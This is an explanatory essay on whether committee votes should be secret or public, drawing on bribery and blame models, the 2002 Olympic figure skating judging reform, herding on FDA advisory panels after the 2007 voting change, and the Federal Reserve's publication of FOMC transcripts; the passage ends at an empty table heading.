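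Requiring unanimity protects a committee against a briber who wants a bill passed, because every yes vote is then pivotal and she has to pay each of the five members more than $10. But it makes blocking a good bill almost free. If the bill would benefit each member by $10, she can promise $10.01 to a member who casts the only no vote and a cent to each member who votes no along with others. All five then vote no for a cent each.

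Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly on whether the bill should need unanimity to pass, and then publicly on the bill. If any one member can impose unanimity, the briber has to compensate all five. If imposing it takes all five votes, she can prevent it by paying one member about $10. But in a committee whose members disagree, letting any one member impose unanimity would give everyone a veto.

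The number of members matters too. With 101 members in the same position, the briber would pay $1.01 if she could see the votes and about $510 if she saw only the decision. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Committees and Special Interests*, likewise find that in some cases a larger committee decides better only if its voting is secret. In the working-paper version, they attribute this to the fact that when votes are public, members can be rewarded for voting insincerely even if their vote does not change the outcome. Hiding votes from interest groups can also help when the groups want opposite decisions, because their efforts do not cancel out.

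In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim treat protection from outside influence as a reason to have a committee at all. Every expert in their basic model knows whether a project is good, so adding members provides no new information and only makes the panel harder to capture.

Outsiders who reward committee members prefer to see how those members vote. *A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees* (Seidmann, 2009) studies members who collect rewards for representing outside interests. With two options, a private committee serves its organisation better than a public one does, but outsiders in symmetric positions do best when the committee is public. Dissenters in a private committee vote for an option that is better for the organisation than the winning one, while those in a public committee vote for a worse one.

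### When voters can punish a corrupt vote

The analysis so far assumes that a member loses nothing by casting a corrupt vote unless it changes the result. If the public can see the vote and dismiss him for it, the briber must also compensate him for losing his seat. The table uses Dal Bó's formulas to show how the cost of capturing the same five-member committee depends on what a seat is worth. The last column adds a case missing from his comparison, in which secrecy protects every member from dismissal.

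| Value of a seat | Public voting | Secret voting, everyone dismissed after a bad bill | Secret voting, nobody dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 cents | $30 | $30 |
| $5 | $25 | $45 | $30 |
| $20 | $90 | $90 | $30 |

When votes are public and a seat is worth $5, the briber pays each of the five members $5 for their seat and again promises to cover the $10 loss only if that member's vote is pivotal. No vote ever is, so the briber never has to cover the loss. When a seat is worth $20, paying all five members for their seats would cost $100, so it is cheaper to buy three members outright at $30 each, for a total of $90.

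In Dal Bó's comparison, secret voting never makes bribery cheaper, because voters dismiss the whole committee when a bad bill passes. This is harsh, since two of the five members may have voted honestly. If voters won't punish the innocent and so dismiss nobody, public voting protects the committee better once a seat is worth more than $6. Dal Bó himself favours public votes when members fear dismissal enough, but his reason is that voters can then remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones.

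This protection depends on voters recognising a bad bill and caring that it passed. A government can offer a constituency a new road in return for its representative's vote, and the voters then have no reason to punish him. If the government promises to compensate each constituency only if its representative's vote decides the outcome, it may again get the bill passed at almost no cost. Party leaders have other ways to put pressure on legislators whose votes they can see.

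### When a little pressure helps

In all these examples, the members would have made the right decision without interference, but the promotion committee in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model would not, because each specialist can veto a good candidate over a small weakness in the specialist's own field.

In a version with two members, one judges research and the other judges teaching, and a candidate's score on each is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Without pressure, each member accepts any candidate who scores above zero in his field.

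This is too strict. A vote to reject matters only when the other member has accepted, and the candidates he accepts score 0.5 on average. The best cutoff for an organisation that values the average of the two scores is −1/3. Scores above that cutoff average +1/3, which exactly offsets a score of −1/3 from the other member.

Now suppose the candidate blames anyone he thinks voted against him, and that a member who is certain to be blamed suffers a cost *b*. When votes are public, voting no brings the full cost whatever the colleague does, but it prevents a bad promotion only if the colleague votes yes. If the colleague does so with probability φ, a member accepts anyone scoring above −*b*/φ. At the best cutoff φ is 2/3, so public voting achieves it when

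*b* = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

When outsiders see only the decision, a rejected candidate has to guess who opposed him. At the same cutoff each member votes no a third of the time and at least one of them does so 5/9 of the time, so the candidate thinks each of them opposed him with probability (1/3)/(5/9), or 3/5. The cost of blame therefore has to be higher to have the same effect:

*b* × 3/5 = 1/3, so *b* = 5/9

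If the committee published the count, the figure would be 4/9.

The next table compares the two rules. The value to the organisation is the chance of a promotion multiplied by the average quality of the people promoted.

| Cost of blame | Public voting: cutoff | Value | Secret voting, only the decision published: cutoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2/9 | −0.33 | 0.148 | −0.14 | 0.140 |
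| 5/9 | −0.67 | 0.116 | −0.33 | 0.148 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.134 |

Public voting is better when the penalty from blame is below about 0.33. Above 0.5, public voting is worse than having no pressure at all, and at 1 the members promote everybody.

Name-Correa and Yildirim prove that the same pattern holds for any committee that needs unanimity, whatever its size and however quality varies. Public voting is better when members care little about blame, and secret voting is better when they care a lot. In between, which rule is better depends on the details. If members care so much about blame that they approve everything under either rule, the two rules give the same result.

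The case for pressure is much weaker under majority rule. If good and bad scores are equally common, as in the example, and a simple majority can approve a promotion, secret voting is always at least as good as public voting, because a single objection no longer blocks a good candidate. Pressure can help when approval requires a larger majority. In one of Name-Correa and Yildirim's examples, where approval needs roughly three quarters of the votes and the penalty for being blamed is 0.1, public voting is better for committees of up to 23 members and secret voting is better for larger ones. Members who also care about the other aspects of a proposal need less pressure, because they are already willing to overlook a small weakness in their own field.

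Before they know who the candidate is, committee members often prefer public voting. Secrecy spreads blame across the committee but does not reduce the total for a given number of no votes. If the candidate judges correctly on average, the blame he wrongly places on members who voted yes equals the blame that members who voted no escape. Members can reduce the total only by casting fewer no votes, and they cast fewer when votes are public. With blame set at 5/9, each member votes no one time in six in public and one time in three in secret. Their expected payoff, after subtracting blame, is 0.023 in public and −0.037 in secret, so they prefer public voting although secret voting is better for the organisation. A member who has already decided to vote no would still prefer secrecy.

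The model assumes that the only person watching wants a yes, however weak the case for it. If someone else blames members for voting yes, only the difference between the two pressures matters. A university has no obvious way to find out whether its professors' fear of blame is closer to 2/9 or 5/9. It may have a better idea of whether they tend to reject good candidates or approve bad ones, and from that it can at least judge whether a little more pressure would help.

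### Figure skating hides its judges

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian figure skating pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge then said that her own federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians, allegedly in return for Russian support for French ice dancers. She later withdrew the statement, but the Canadians also received gold medals. The International Skating Union, which runs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark. Spectators could still see the marks, so the reform resembled publishing a vote count without names.

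The union wanted to make deals between judges harder to enforce. A judge who had promised to favour another country's skater could now break the promise and deny it. But Zitzewitz (2014) points out in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that the change also stopped most attempts by outsiders to monitor the judges.

To find out which effect was larger, Zitzewitz studied how much a skater gains from having a judge of the same nationality on the panel. The gain can come from that judge's own favouritism and from votes arranged with colleagues. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, the data included 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the judges' names were public, and 23 from 2002 to 2004. The gain increased slightly after the reform.

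This is evidence against the reform, but it doesn't prove that secrecy made judges less honest. The union also changed other parts of the judging system, including how it turned marks into results, and those changes could have caused a small increase. The combined measure also doesn't separate favouritism from vote trading, so deals may have become rarer while judges favoured their own skaters more openly. Separating the two would require knowing which judge gave which mark, which the reform concealed.

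Secrecy affects these two kinds of misconduct differently. A judge who favours a skater from home acts alone, so hiding his name only removes the risk that someone will notice. A judge who trades votes depends on a partner, and secrecy gives each of them a chance to cheat the other. Even then, the partners often know more than outsiders such as journalists and statisticians, who have only the published marks. If five judges have agreed to favour a skater and only four high marks appear, all five know that somebody broke the agreement. They may also talk afterwards, and they may need each other's help at the next championship.

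The worst arrangement is therefore to hide the votes from the public but not from the people making the deals. Dal Bó makes the same point about a briber with a spy on the committee. If the briber can find out how members voted, publishing the votes is strictly better, because the public then knows as much as she does. A show of hands behind closed doors can have this weakness when the briber has a contact in the room.

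Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores again, and the union restored the names in 2016. But publishing names had not been enough to keep judges honest before 2002. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) presents ski jumping as a better model. Its judges tend to offset a colleague's national bias, and biased judges are less likely to be picked for the Olympics, whereas in figure skating they were more likely to be picked. This is probably because ski jumping chose its Olympic judges centrally, while national skating federations chose their own and could see from the published marks which judges had been loyal.

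## Do members copy one another when they can see each other's votes?

Colleagues can also influence a member's vote, without bribes or threats. When members vote aloud in turn, a member may follow the earlier votes for two reasons. Those votes are evidence of what her colleagues know, which psychologists call informational influence. It is also unpleasant to disagree openly with people whose opinion of her matters, which they call normative influence. Hiding the earlier votes from her removes that evidence, while hiding her own vote from her colleagues makes it easier to disagree with them.

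### How two votes can decide for nine

Suppose nine panel members vote in turn on a medicine that has a 50% chance of working. Each has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and each wants her own vote to be right. If the first two vote yes, the third infers that both had favourable signals. If her own signal is unfavourable, it cancels only one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance that the medicine works, so she votes yes against her own evidence. The fourth member realises that the third would have voted yes whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her vote and faces the same calculation. He and everyone after him therefore vote yes whatever their own signals, a pattern economists call herding.

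If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the next two members are in the same position as the first two were. The table compares this panel with one that votes simultaneously. A member who finds the evidence evenly balanced is assumed to follow her own signal.

| Nine members, signals right 70% of the time | Simultaneous voting | Sequential voting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 90% | 84% |
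| All nine agree | 4% | 58% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 99.95% | 84% |

When nine experts vote in turn and can see earlier votes, a 9–0 result may reflect the information of only two of them. This harms accuracy more in larger committees. A committee of three is right 78.4% of the time whether or not its members can see each other's votes.

A member who cared only about the panel's decision would have no reason to copy colleagues who followed their signals. Her vote would matter only if the other eight split 4–4, and then their signals would cancel out. Showing outsiders how each member voted gives members a reason to care whether their own vote was right, so it can encourage them to copy one another.

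### Disagreeing aloud and on paper

To study the discomfort of disagreeing, the psychologist Solomon Asch used a task so easy that other people's answers should have carried almost no information. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant sat among students who were secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, while people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

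In one variant of the line-judging experiment, the participant heard the others' answers but wrote his down privately. Errors fell by about two thirds, so most of the conformity seems to have come from having to disagree aloud. The rest presumably came from people who doubted what they saw. The balance between these two causes is probably different on a drug panel, because trial data are much harder to read than the length of a line and a colleague's vote is therefore better evidence.

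### What the FDA changed in 2007

In Asch's variant, participants knew the others' answers but kept their own private. The FDA's voting reform did the reverse, so panelists now vote without knowing how their colleagues are voting, but shortly afterwards everyone learns how each panelist voted.

Before the FDA reformed its voting procedure, members of its advisory panels voted aloud, one after another. When a panel voted in 1999 on whether to approve the painkiller Vioxx, the chairman started with a Dr. Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 over its risks, and critics accused the FDA of being too close to the drug industry. In 2005 a panel voted narrowly to let the drug return, and *The New York Times* found that ten of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics also suspected that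 conformity on the panels favoured the companies. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) covers 38 votes from before the reform, of which 17 were unanimous.

In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA reasoned that early votes might sway later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing, and that the risk might be greater in front of a passionate audience. It dismissed secret ballots in one sentence, saying that the public should be able to know which expert holds each opinion. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone, including the agency's fiercest critics, had seriously considered secret ballots as a protection against company influence.

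The reform is therefore evidence about hiding votes from colleagues during the vote, not from outsiders. A panelist who can't see her colleagues' votes can still conform if the discussion has shown her where the majority stands.

The reform also moved members' explanations of their votes to after the vote. Before 2007, members explained their votes as they cast them, so later voters heard arguments along with the votes. Some of the agreement in that period may have come from members being persuaded by those arguments rather than herding.

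### How many votes did panelists copy?

Experts who have read the same trial data often agree without copying anyone, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of copying. To separate copying from independent agreement, Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, compared votes before and after panels switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously.

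In Newham and Midjord's model, each panelist has a private signal and wants her vote to match the truth. Some panelists ignore earlier votes, while "herd types" take them into account. Nobody can copy in a simultaneous vote, so Newham and Midjord used the agreement in those votes, which comes from the evidence alone, to estimate how accurate the panelists' own judgements are. They then used the order of the sequential votes to detect herd types. If everyone ignored earlier votes, the yeses and noes on a divided panel would come in no particular order, whereas copying produces runs of identical votes. Members voted in seating order, which was unrelated to their education or whether they were regular members, so the runs are unlikely to come from similar people sitting together.

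Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that copying changed only about 9% of sequential votes. The second figure is lower because earlier votes matter only when a panelist would otherwise have voted differently and her own evidence is weak enough to be outweighed. On their estimates, a panelist votes yes if she is at least 58% sure that yes is the right answer. With an even prior, a yes from the first voter would sway a panelist who was willing to follow others and whose own evidence had left her between roughly 21% and 58% sure. Above that range she would have voted yes anyway, and below it she would still vote no.

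Each question had about 13 votes, so 9% is little more than one copied vote per question, but that is enough to remove many lone dissents. In simulations with these estimates, sequential voting raised the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 16 percentage points, which is most of the 19-point difference in the real data.

Temporary members were more likely to be herd types than regular members (55% against 38%), and patient representatives were the least likely (32%). Newham and Midjord also conclude that simultaneous voting combines the panel's information better than sequential voting. Herds usually form in the right direction, but the rare wrong ones do enough damage to make sequential voting worse overall. The damage is greatest when members' information is poor, or when later voters overlook that earlier voters may have been copying too. This comparison is based on simulated votes, not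 on what happened to the drugs.

The model treats all copying as a search for information. But panelists who followed the others to avoid embarrassment would produce the same runs of identical votes, so the estimates cannot show how much copying came from each motive. Andrew Saab, a researcher at Northwestern University, interprets the pattern differently in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* (2025). He concludes that even experts want to conform to their group and that this desire can override their private information. He also measured the quality of the discussions from their transcripts and found less conformity after good ones. That finding is consistent with either motive, because members who have already heard each other's reasons have less to learn from each other's votes and may also find it easier to dissent.

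### Did the new procedure change the discussion?

If good discussion reduces copying, it matters whether the voting procedure affects how members talk. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, examines this question using 563 FDA panel meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26% after the reform. After adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the panels' membership, the fall is smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

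The study's explanation is that the voting procedure affects how members behave in the discussion beforehand. A member who knows she will hear some of her colleagues' votes before casting her own can be passive during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out what the others know before the vote.

Its first new result is that discussions became broader. The researchers used software that places words in a 100-dimensional space according to their meaning, and measured how widely the words in each transcript were spread. The spread grew by an average of 3.3% in each dimension, a small but statistically significant increase. The share of questions addressed to a voting member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Speaking time became more equal. Members also spoke more positively and spontaneously, and differed less in how confident they sounded.

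The study also found that this broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Once the analysis allows for it, the remaining effect of the voting procedure is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against herding, because the estimate of the remaining effect is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than the study's estimate of the whole effect. A drug that is hard to judge may also lead to both a broader discussion and a split vote, without the discussion causing the split.

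Another part of the reform could also explain the broader discussions. In the same guidance, the FDA told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and to ask all members for their views before the vote. If quieter members spoke more after 2007, it may have been because their chairs asked them to. All the panels changed at the same time, so there is no unreformed group for comparison.

The two studies of the reform are also hard to reconcile. Newham and Midjord use the later votes to estimate how accurate panelists' judgements were before any copying. If better discussions had made those judgements more varied or more accurate, the later votes would be a poor guide to what earlier panels would have done without copying. The order of the sequential votes is still evidence that panelists did some copying, but the 9% figure is less certain than its small margin of error suggests.

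*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, by Broniatowski and Magee, shows that members can influence each other even when they vote at the same moment. It examined divided votes from 1997 to 2005 on one FDA panel that assesses devices for the heart and blood vessels. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, both when votes were sequential (P = 0.0058) and when they were simultaneous (P = 0.045).

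Simple herding would produce the opposite pattern, with the last people to vote being the most willing to join the majority. Perhaps the first speakers shaped their colleagues' opinions, and those who spoke last had too little time to change them. This evidence comes from a single panel. In Newham and Midjord's much larger sample, late voters in a sequence were, if anything, slightly more likely to repeat the vote before theirs. Still, a chair who wants independent votes would do well to vary who speaks first.

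### When fear of dissent makes directors talk

Conformity can also be useful, because it can give members a reason to share what they know before an open vote. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) describes a company director who has bad news about a merger that the chief executive supports. Explaining her doubts to the other directors would take effort and might annoy him, and in a secret ballot she can quietly vote against the merger instead. If the vote is open, she risks being the only one to oppose him, so she has a strong reason to persuade her colleagues beforehand.

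Pressure to conform can improve the decision if it leads members to share what they know before the vote, because a vote alone conveys very little. Eight directors with mildly good news will outvote one who knows of a disaster, unless she tells them about it. In the 2010 version of *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards*, Malenko proves that some pressure to conform is better than none, provided that explaining what one knows takes effort, but not so much that nobody would do it. If members cannot talk before the vote, the pressure only does harm.

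The same model suggests that the benefit is small on a large board. Each director knows one part of what the decision is worth, and speaks up if her news is good or bad enough to justify the effort *c*. The threshold is

√(*c* / (1 − 1/(*N*(1 + *Nr*))))

where *N* is the number of directors and *r* is the strength of the pressure to conform. With two directors, raising the pressure from nothing to its extreme lowers the threshold by 29%. With nine directors it falls by less than 6%, and with 13, about the size of an FDA panel, by 4%. On a large board, a director already has most of the votes to gain by speaking, so the fear of standing alone adds little.

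Malenko also assumes that directors feel no pressure to conform during discussion, because they can meet without the chief executive or support their views with hard evidence. She cites a survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they feared looking incompetent in front of their peers. If that fear extends to the discussion, open voting will not help.

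Her argument is consistent with the FDA evidence. Under the new procedure, panelists can no longer wait to see how the majority votes, but their own votes still become public. They therefore have more reason than before to find out what their colleagues think and to share what they know. A fully secret ballot would weaken this incentive by removing the risk of being seen to vote alone. The broader discussions after 2007 are therefore not evidence that a secret ballot would broaden them further.

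### Are fewer unanimous votes a good sign?

A panel can vote unanimously less often without giving better advice. If members pooled everything they knew and had the same standards, they would always agree. But FDA panelists have different standards. Newham and Midjord estimate that consumer representatives vote yes only if they are at least 67% sure a drug is worth approving, while patient representatives need to be only 49% sure. If the whole panel were 60% sure, the patient representative would vote for the drug and the consumer representative against it.

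The reform should make unanimous votes more informative. The FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. If the agency gives unanimity that much extra weight, it needs to know that later voters did not just copy earlier ones.

The study's third new result is more direct evidence about the quality of advice. The study follows 215 new drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, and counts those that later had problems, such as a boxed warning, the strongest safety warning on an American drug label.

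| Outcome after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because of safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Approved with a boxed warning, later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Panels recommended 67% of applications before the reform and 72% after it, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. But newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. When the analysis allows for that, only the fall in new boxed warnings remains statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still favours simultaneous voting but rests on just 11 cases, and the very imprecise estimate for stronger warnings points the other way.

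New boxed warnings may also have fallen because the agency became quicker to put warnings on labels after Vioxx, leaving fewer to add later. In the earlier group, 39% of the drugs had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53% in the later one. Better panels could also explain this increase, since spotting risks in time is part of their job. Nobody can count how often panels wrongly turned down good drugs, because those drugs rarely reach the market. The results are encouraging, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the voting procedure.

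### What panel members want, and what the FDA does now

Panel members want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports interviews with 30 current and former members between January and July 2024. When asked how crucial it was for them to vote on products, 87% gave the top score of five. In a larger survey by the consultancy 3D Communications, 95% of more than 400 members wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. People who have given their time to a panel may well overrate the importance of their votes, and neither question was about secrecy. The federation also recommended that the FDA explicitly rule out sequential voting, since the agency's guidance is not binding.

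The FDA consults its panels less often than it used to, which is a bigger change than any in the voting procedure. It referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a panel, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Robert Califf, then the head of the agency, suggested that panels need not vote at every meeting. In July 2025 the agency held the first of a new kind of "expert panel", on hormone therapy. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the speakers gave their opinions one after another, and the agency did not ask them to deliberate or make a recommendation.

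The established committees still vote, and the FDA still lists the 2008 guidance as final. In June 2026 one committee unanimously backed a flu vaccine (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to support wider access to two peptides (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide campaign to recruit committee members. Simultaneous voting may matter most for these new members, since Newham and Midjord found that people attending their first meeting were especially likely to vote with the majority when they could hear others vote first.

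## What changed when central banks published their debates and votes?

The FDA's reform hid panelists' votes from one another for a few moments. The US Federal Reserve, by contrast, agreed in 1993 to publish, after a five-year delay, what its members said before they voted on interest rates. It already published the votes with names, so only the debate became more public.

The Fed sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year. Nineteen people take part: seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Only twelve vote at each meeting, because most of the presidents take turns. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, members first described how they saw the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted.

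### The transcripts in the archive

Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after transcribing them nearly word for word, and they kept the transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, recount that Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secretiveness, pressed it to open up, and that most members learned of the transcripts during a conference call in October 1993. The Fed quickly agreed to release the existing transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to new meetings in February 1995, but members had assumed since November 1993 that it would.

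Greenspan had argued against publication. He told Congress that committee members would no longer risk voicing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and that the record would become bland and sterile.

The episode is useful to researchers because the members did not choose or expect the change, and because the older transcripts record what they said when they thought nobody would ever read it. Financial markets also don't react to remarks published after a five-year delay, so any change in how members spoke probably came from concern for their reputations.

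### Fewer members disagreed aloud

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member agreed with the rate Greenspan proposed. According to a later correction, voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. Members without a vote disagreed aloud more often, at 19.3%. The original article had put the rates of spoken disagreement at 28% for voting members and 34% for the others. Meade suggests that members cast a dissenting vote only when they disagreed strongly. Some may have thought that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or that the chairman deserved support because he had to defend the decision before Congress. She mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of official decisions.

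*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares the meetings before and after the discovery of the transcripts. In its model, concern for reputation can make members hold back objections that the public will eventually read. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. A 2004 version of the paper reports the same for opinions on the "bias", a formal hint about the direction of the next rate change.

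As a check, they applied the same analysis to the official votes and found that the release of the transcripts had not affected them. This was the expected result, because the official votes had always been public.

The raw counts make this check look less reassuring. Swank and colleagues took them from the same data, leaving out 1993 itself:

| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
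| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with the proposed rate | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| – governors | 17 | 5 |
| – presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissented in the official vote | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| – governors | 16 | 2 |
| – presidents | 19 | 11 |

Spoken disagreement fell by 44%. That is about 2.5 times the standard error if every opinion counts as independent, but the same people spoke at meeting after meeting, so this probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Dissenting votes fell by even more, 63%. Meade and Stasavage's analysis implies that economic conditions explain the fall in dissenting votes. If so, members were agreeing more for reasons unrelated to the transcripts. They try to adjust for those reasons when estimating the fall in spoken disagreement, but they can only adjust for the ones they measure.

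Meade and Stasavage also found a fall in the share of all members who objected in the discussion and then voted with Greenspan. This share fell because fewer members objected. Among those who did object, the share who then voted for his rate hardly changed (27 of 48 before, 16 of 27 after).

### Did the argument move to another room?

Swank and colleagues explain the same data differently. They expect members of an open committee to settle their differences in private beforehand. That would reduce both spoken and official dissent, as happened at the Fed. It would also explain why members began reading prepared statements.

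Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one talks before FOMC meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan did visit the governors individually beforehand. Later, Greenspan shared his views at a governors' meeting held the day before, which Meyer found a much more genuine exchange of ideas than the FOMC meeting. The regional presidents were not at these discussions. If disagreement had moved there, governors' open disagreement at FOMC meetings should have fallen more than presidents' did, which is what happened after 1993, when governors disagreed aloud 71% less often and presidents 29% less often.

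The longer record shows the same split. According to Calomiris (2020), presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. His totals imply that governors cast more than half of the dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, 204 out of 373. He too thinks that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

None of this shows that the transcripts caused the private talks. Meyer joined the Fed in 1996 and couldn't have seen whether Greenspan was already making his visits before 1993. The board's membership also changed during these years, as President Clinton appointed several academic economists.

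The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If members keep quiet because they fear looking foolish, the committee loses what they know. If governors argue in private, they still pool their information with the chairman, but the presidents miss the discussion, and the public gets a transcript of a meeting held after most of the decisions had already been made.

### How newcomers changed the way they spoke

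Hansen and colleagues studied how members talked, not just whether they dissented. They counted words, questions and numbers, and estimated how much of each speech was about each topic using a program that finds words that tend to occur together. They followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993 from four years before the change to four years after it.

Simply comparing the two periods could mislead, because the economy also changed and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, perhaps removing some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about newcomers, who have more to gain or lose from making an impression. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career ahead of him and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition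 to Governors".

The table gives the average change for all members and how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. Figures are percentages of the average before the change, and a dash means the estimate is not statistically significant.

| | Discussion of the economy: all members | Newcomers compared with veterans | Discussion of policy: all members | Newcomers compared with veterans |
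|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | – | +30% | – |
| Separate statements | – | – | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | – | – | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, newcomers began to quote more figures and cover a wider range of topics, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as discipline, since people who expect an audience prepare more carefully. In the discussion of policy, where members have to react to the chairman's proposal, newcomers asked fewer questions, gave a few long statements, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language that usually accompanies dissent. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as conformity.

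To weigh discipline against conformity, they measured influence much as a search engine ranks web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics she raised. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how they measured similarity. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

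The evidence for both effects has weaknesses. Hansen and colleagues ran a placebo test, treating October 1990 as the date of the change. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. The placebo estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it makes the 48% in the table weaker evidence that newcomers worked harder. The evidence that newcomers spent more time talking about data is stronger, because the placebo estimate for that is in the opposite direction.

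Newcomers' language suggested less dissent, a sign of conformity. But when Hansen and colleagues used the direct record of who disagreed with Greenspan, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

Influence over topics is also an indirect measure of useful information. A newcomer who brings up inventories may get everyone talking about them without helping the committee choose a better interest rate. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that American monetary policy improved.

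Their results cast doubt on private meetings as a full explanation. The main results became stronger when they left out every governor except the chairman, even though the presidents took no part in the governors' private talks. Governors may have taken their arguments elsewhere while inexperienced presidents prepared more and challenged colleagues less.

Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing the parts of a meeting that members prepare for and keeping private the parts where they think aloud. The Bank of England adopted a similar approach. Its rate-setters have tended to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after an eight-year delay.

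### Were the recommendations any better?

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate the effect on decisions directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 FOMC meetings between 1970 and 2008. After the change, disagreement with the chairman fell by about 10 percentage points from 29% among governors, and by no more than 4 points among presidents.

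Nobody can observe which interest rate was right, so Iaryczower and colleagues built a model to infer it. In the model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Some committee members know which it is. The rest have imperfect information, may lean towards high or low rates, and want outsiders to think they are experts. The researchers used economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations to estimate how well informed each member was, which way each one leaned, and how much reputation mattered.

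They found that published debate made members' recommendations more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the recommendations were more accurate overall, but someone who worried mainly about inflation would have preferred the closed debate.

Publishing the debates helped mainly by leading members to set aside their own leanings. Governors usually favour lower rates than presidents do, but this gap narrowed once members knew the public would read the transcripts, because a member who always argues for low rates looks neither expert nor impartial. Publication also did some harm of the kind Levy describes, because members, and presidents in particular, contradicted what outsiders expected more often than their information justified. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the benefit was larger than the harm.

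Whether a recommendation counts as correct depends on the model's assumptions. The model also assumes that before 1993 outsiders saw only the committee's decision, although they could in fact read each member's official vote. Iaryczower and colleagues argue that this simplification is reasonable because official votes were nearly unanimous and revealed little.

### How four central banks publish their votes now

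| Bank | Votes | Record of the debate |
|---|---|---|
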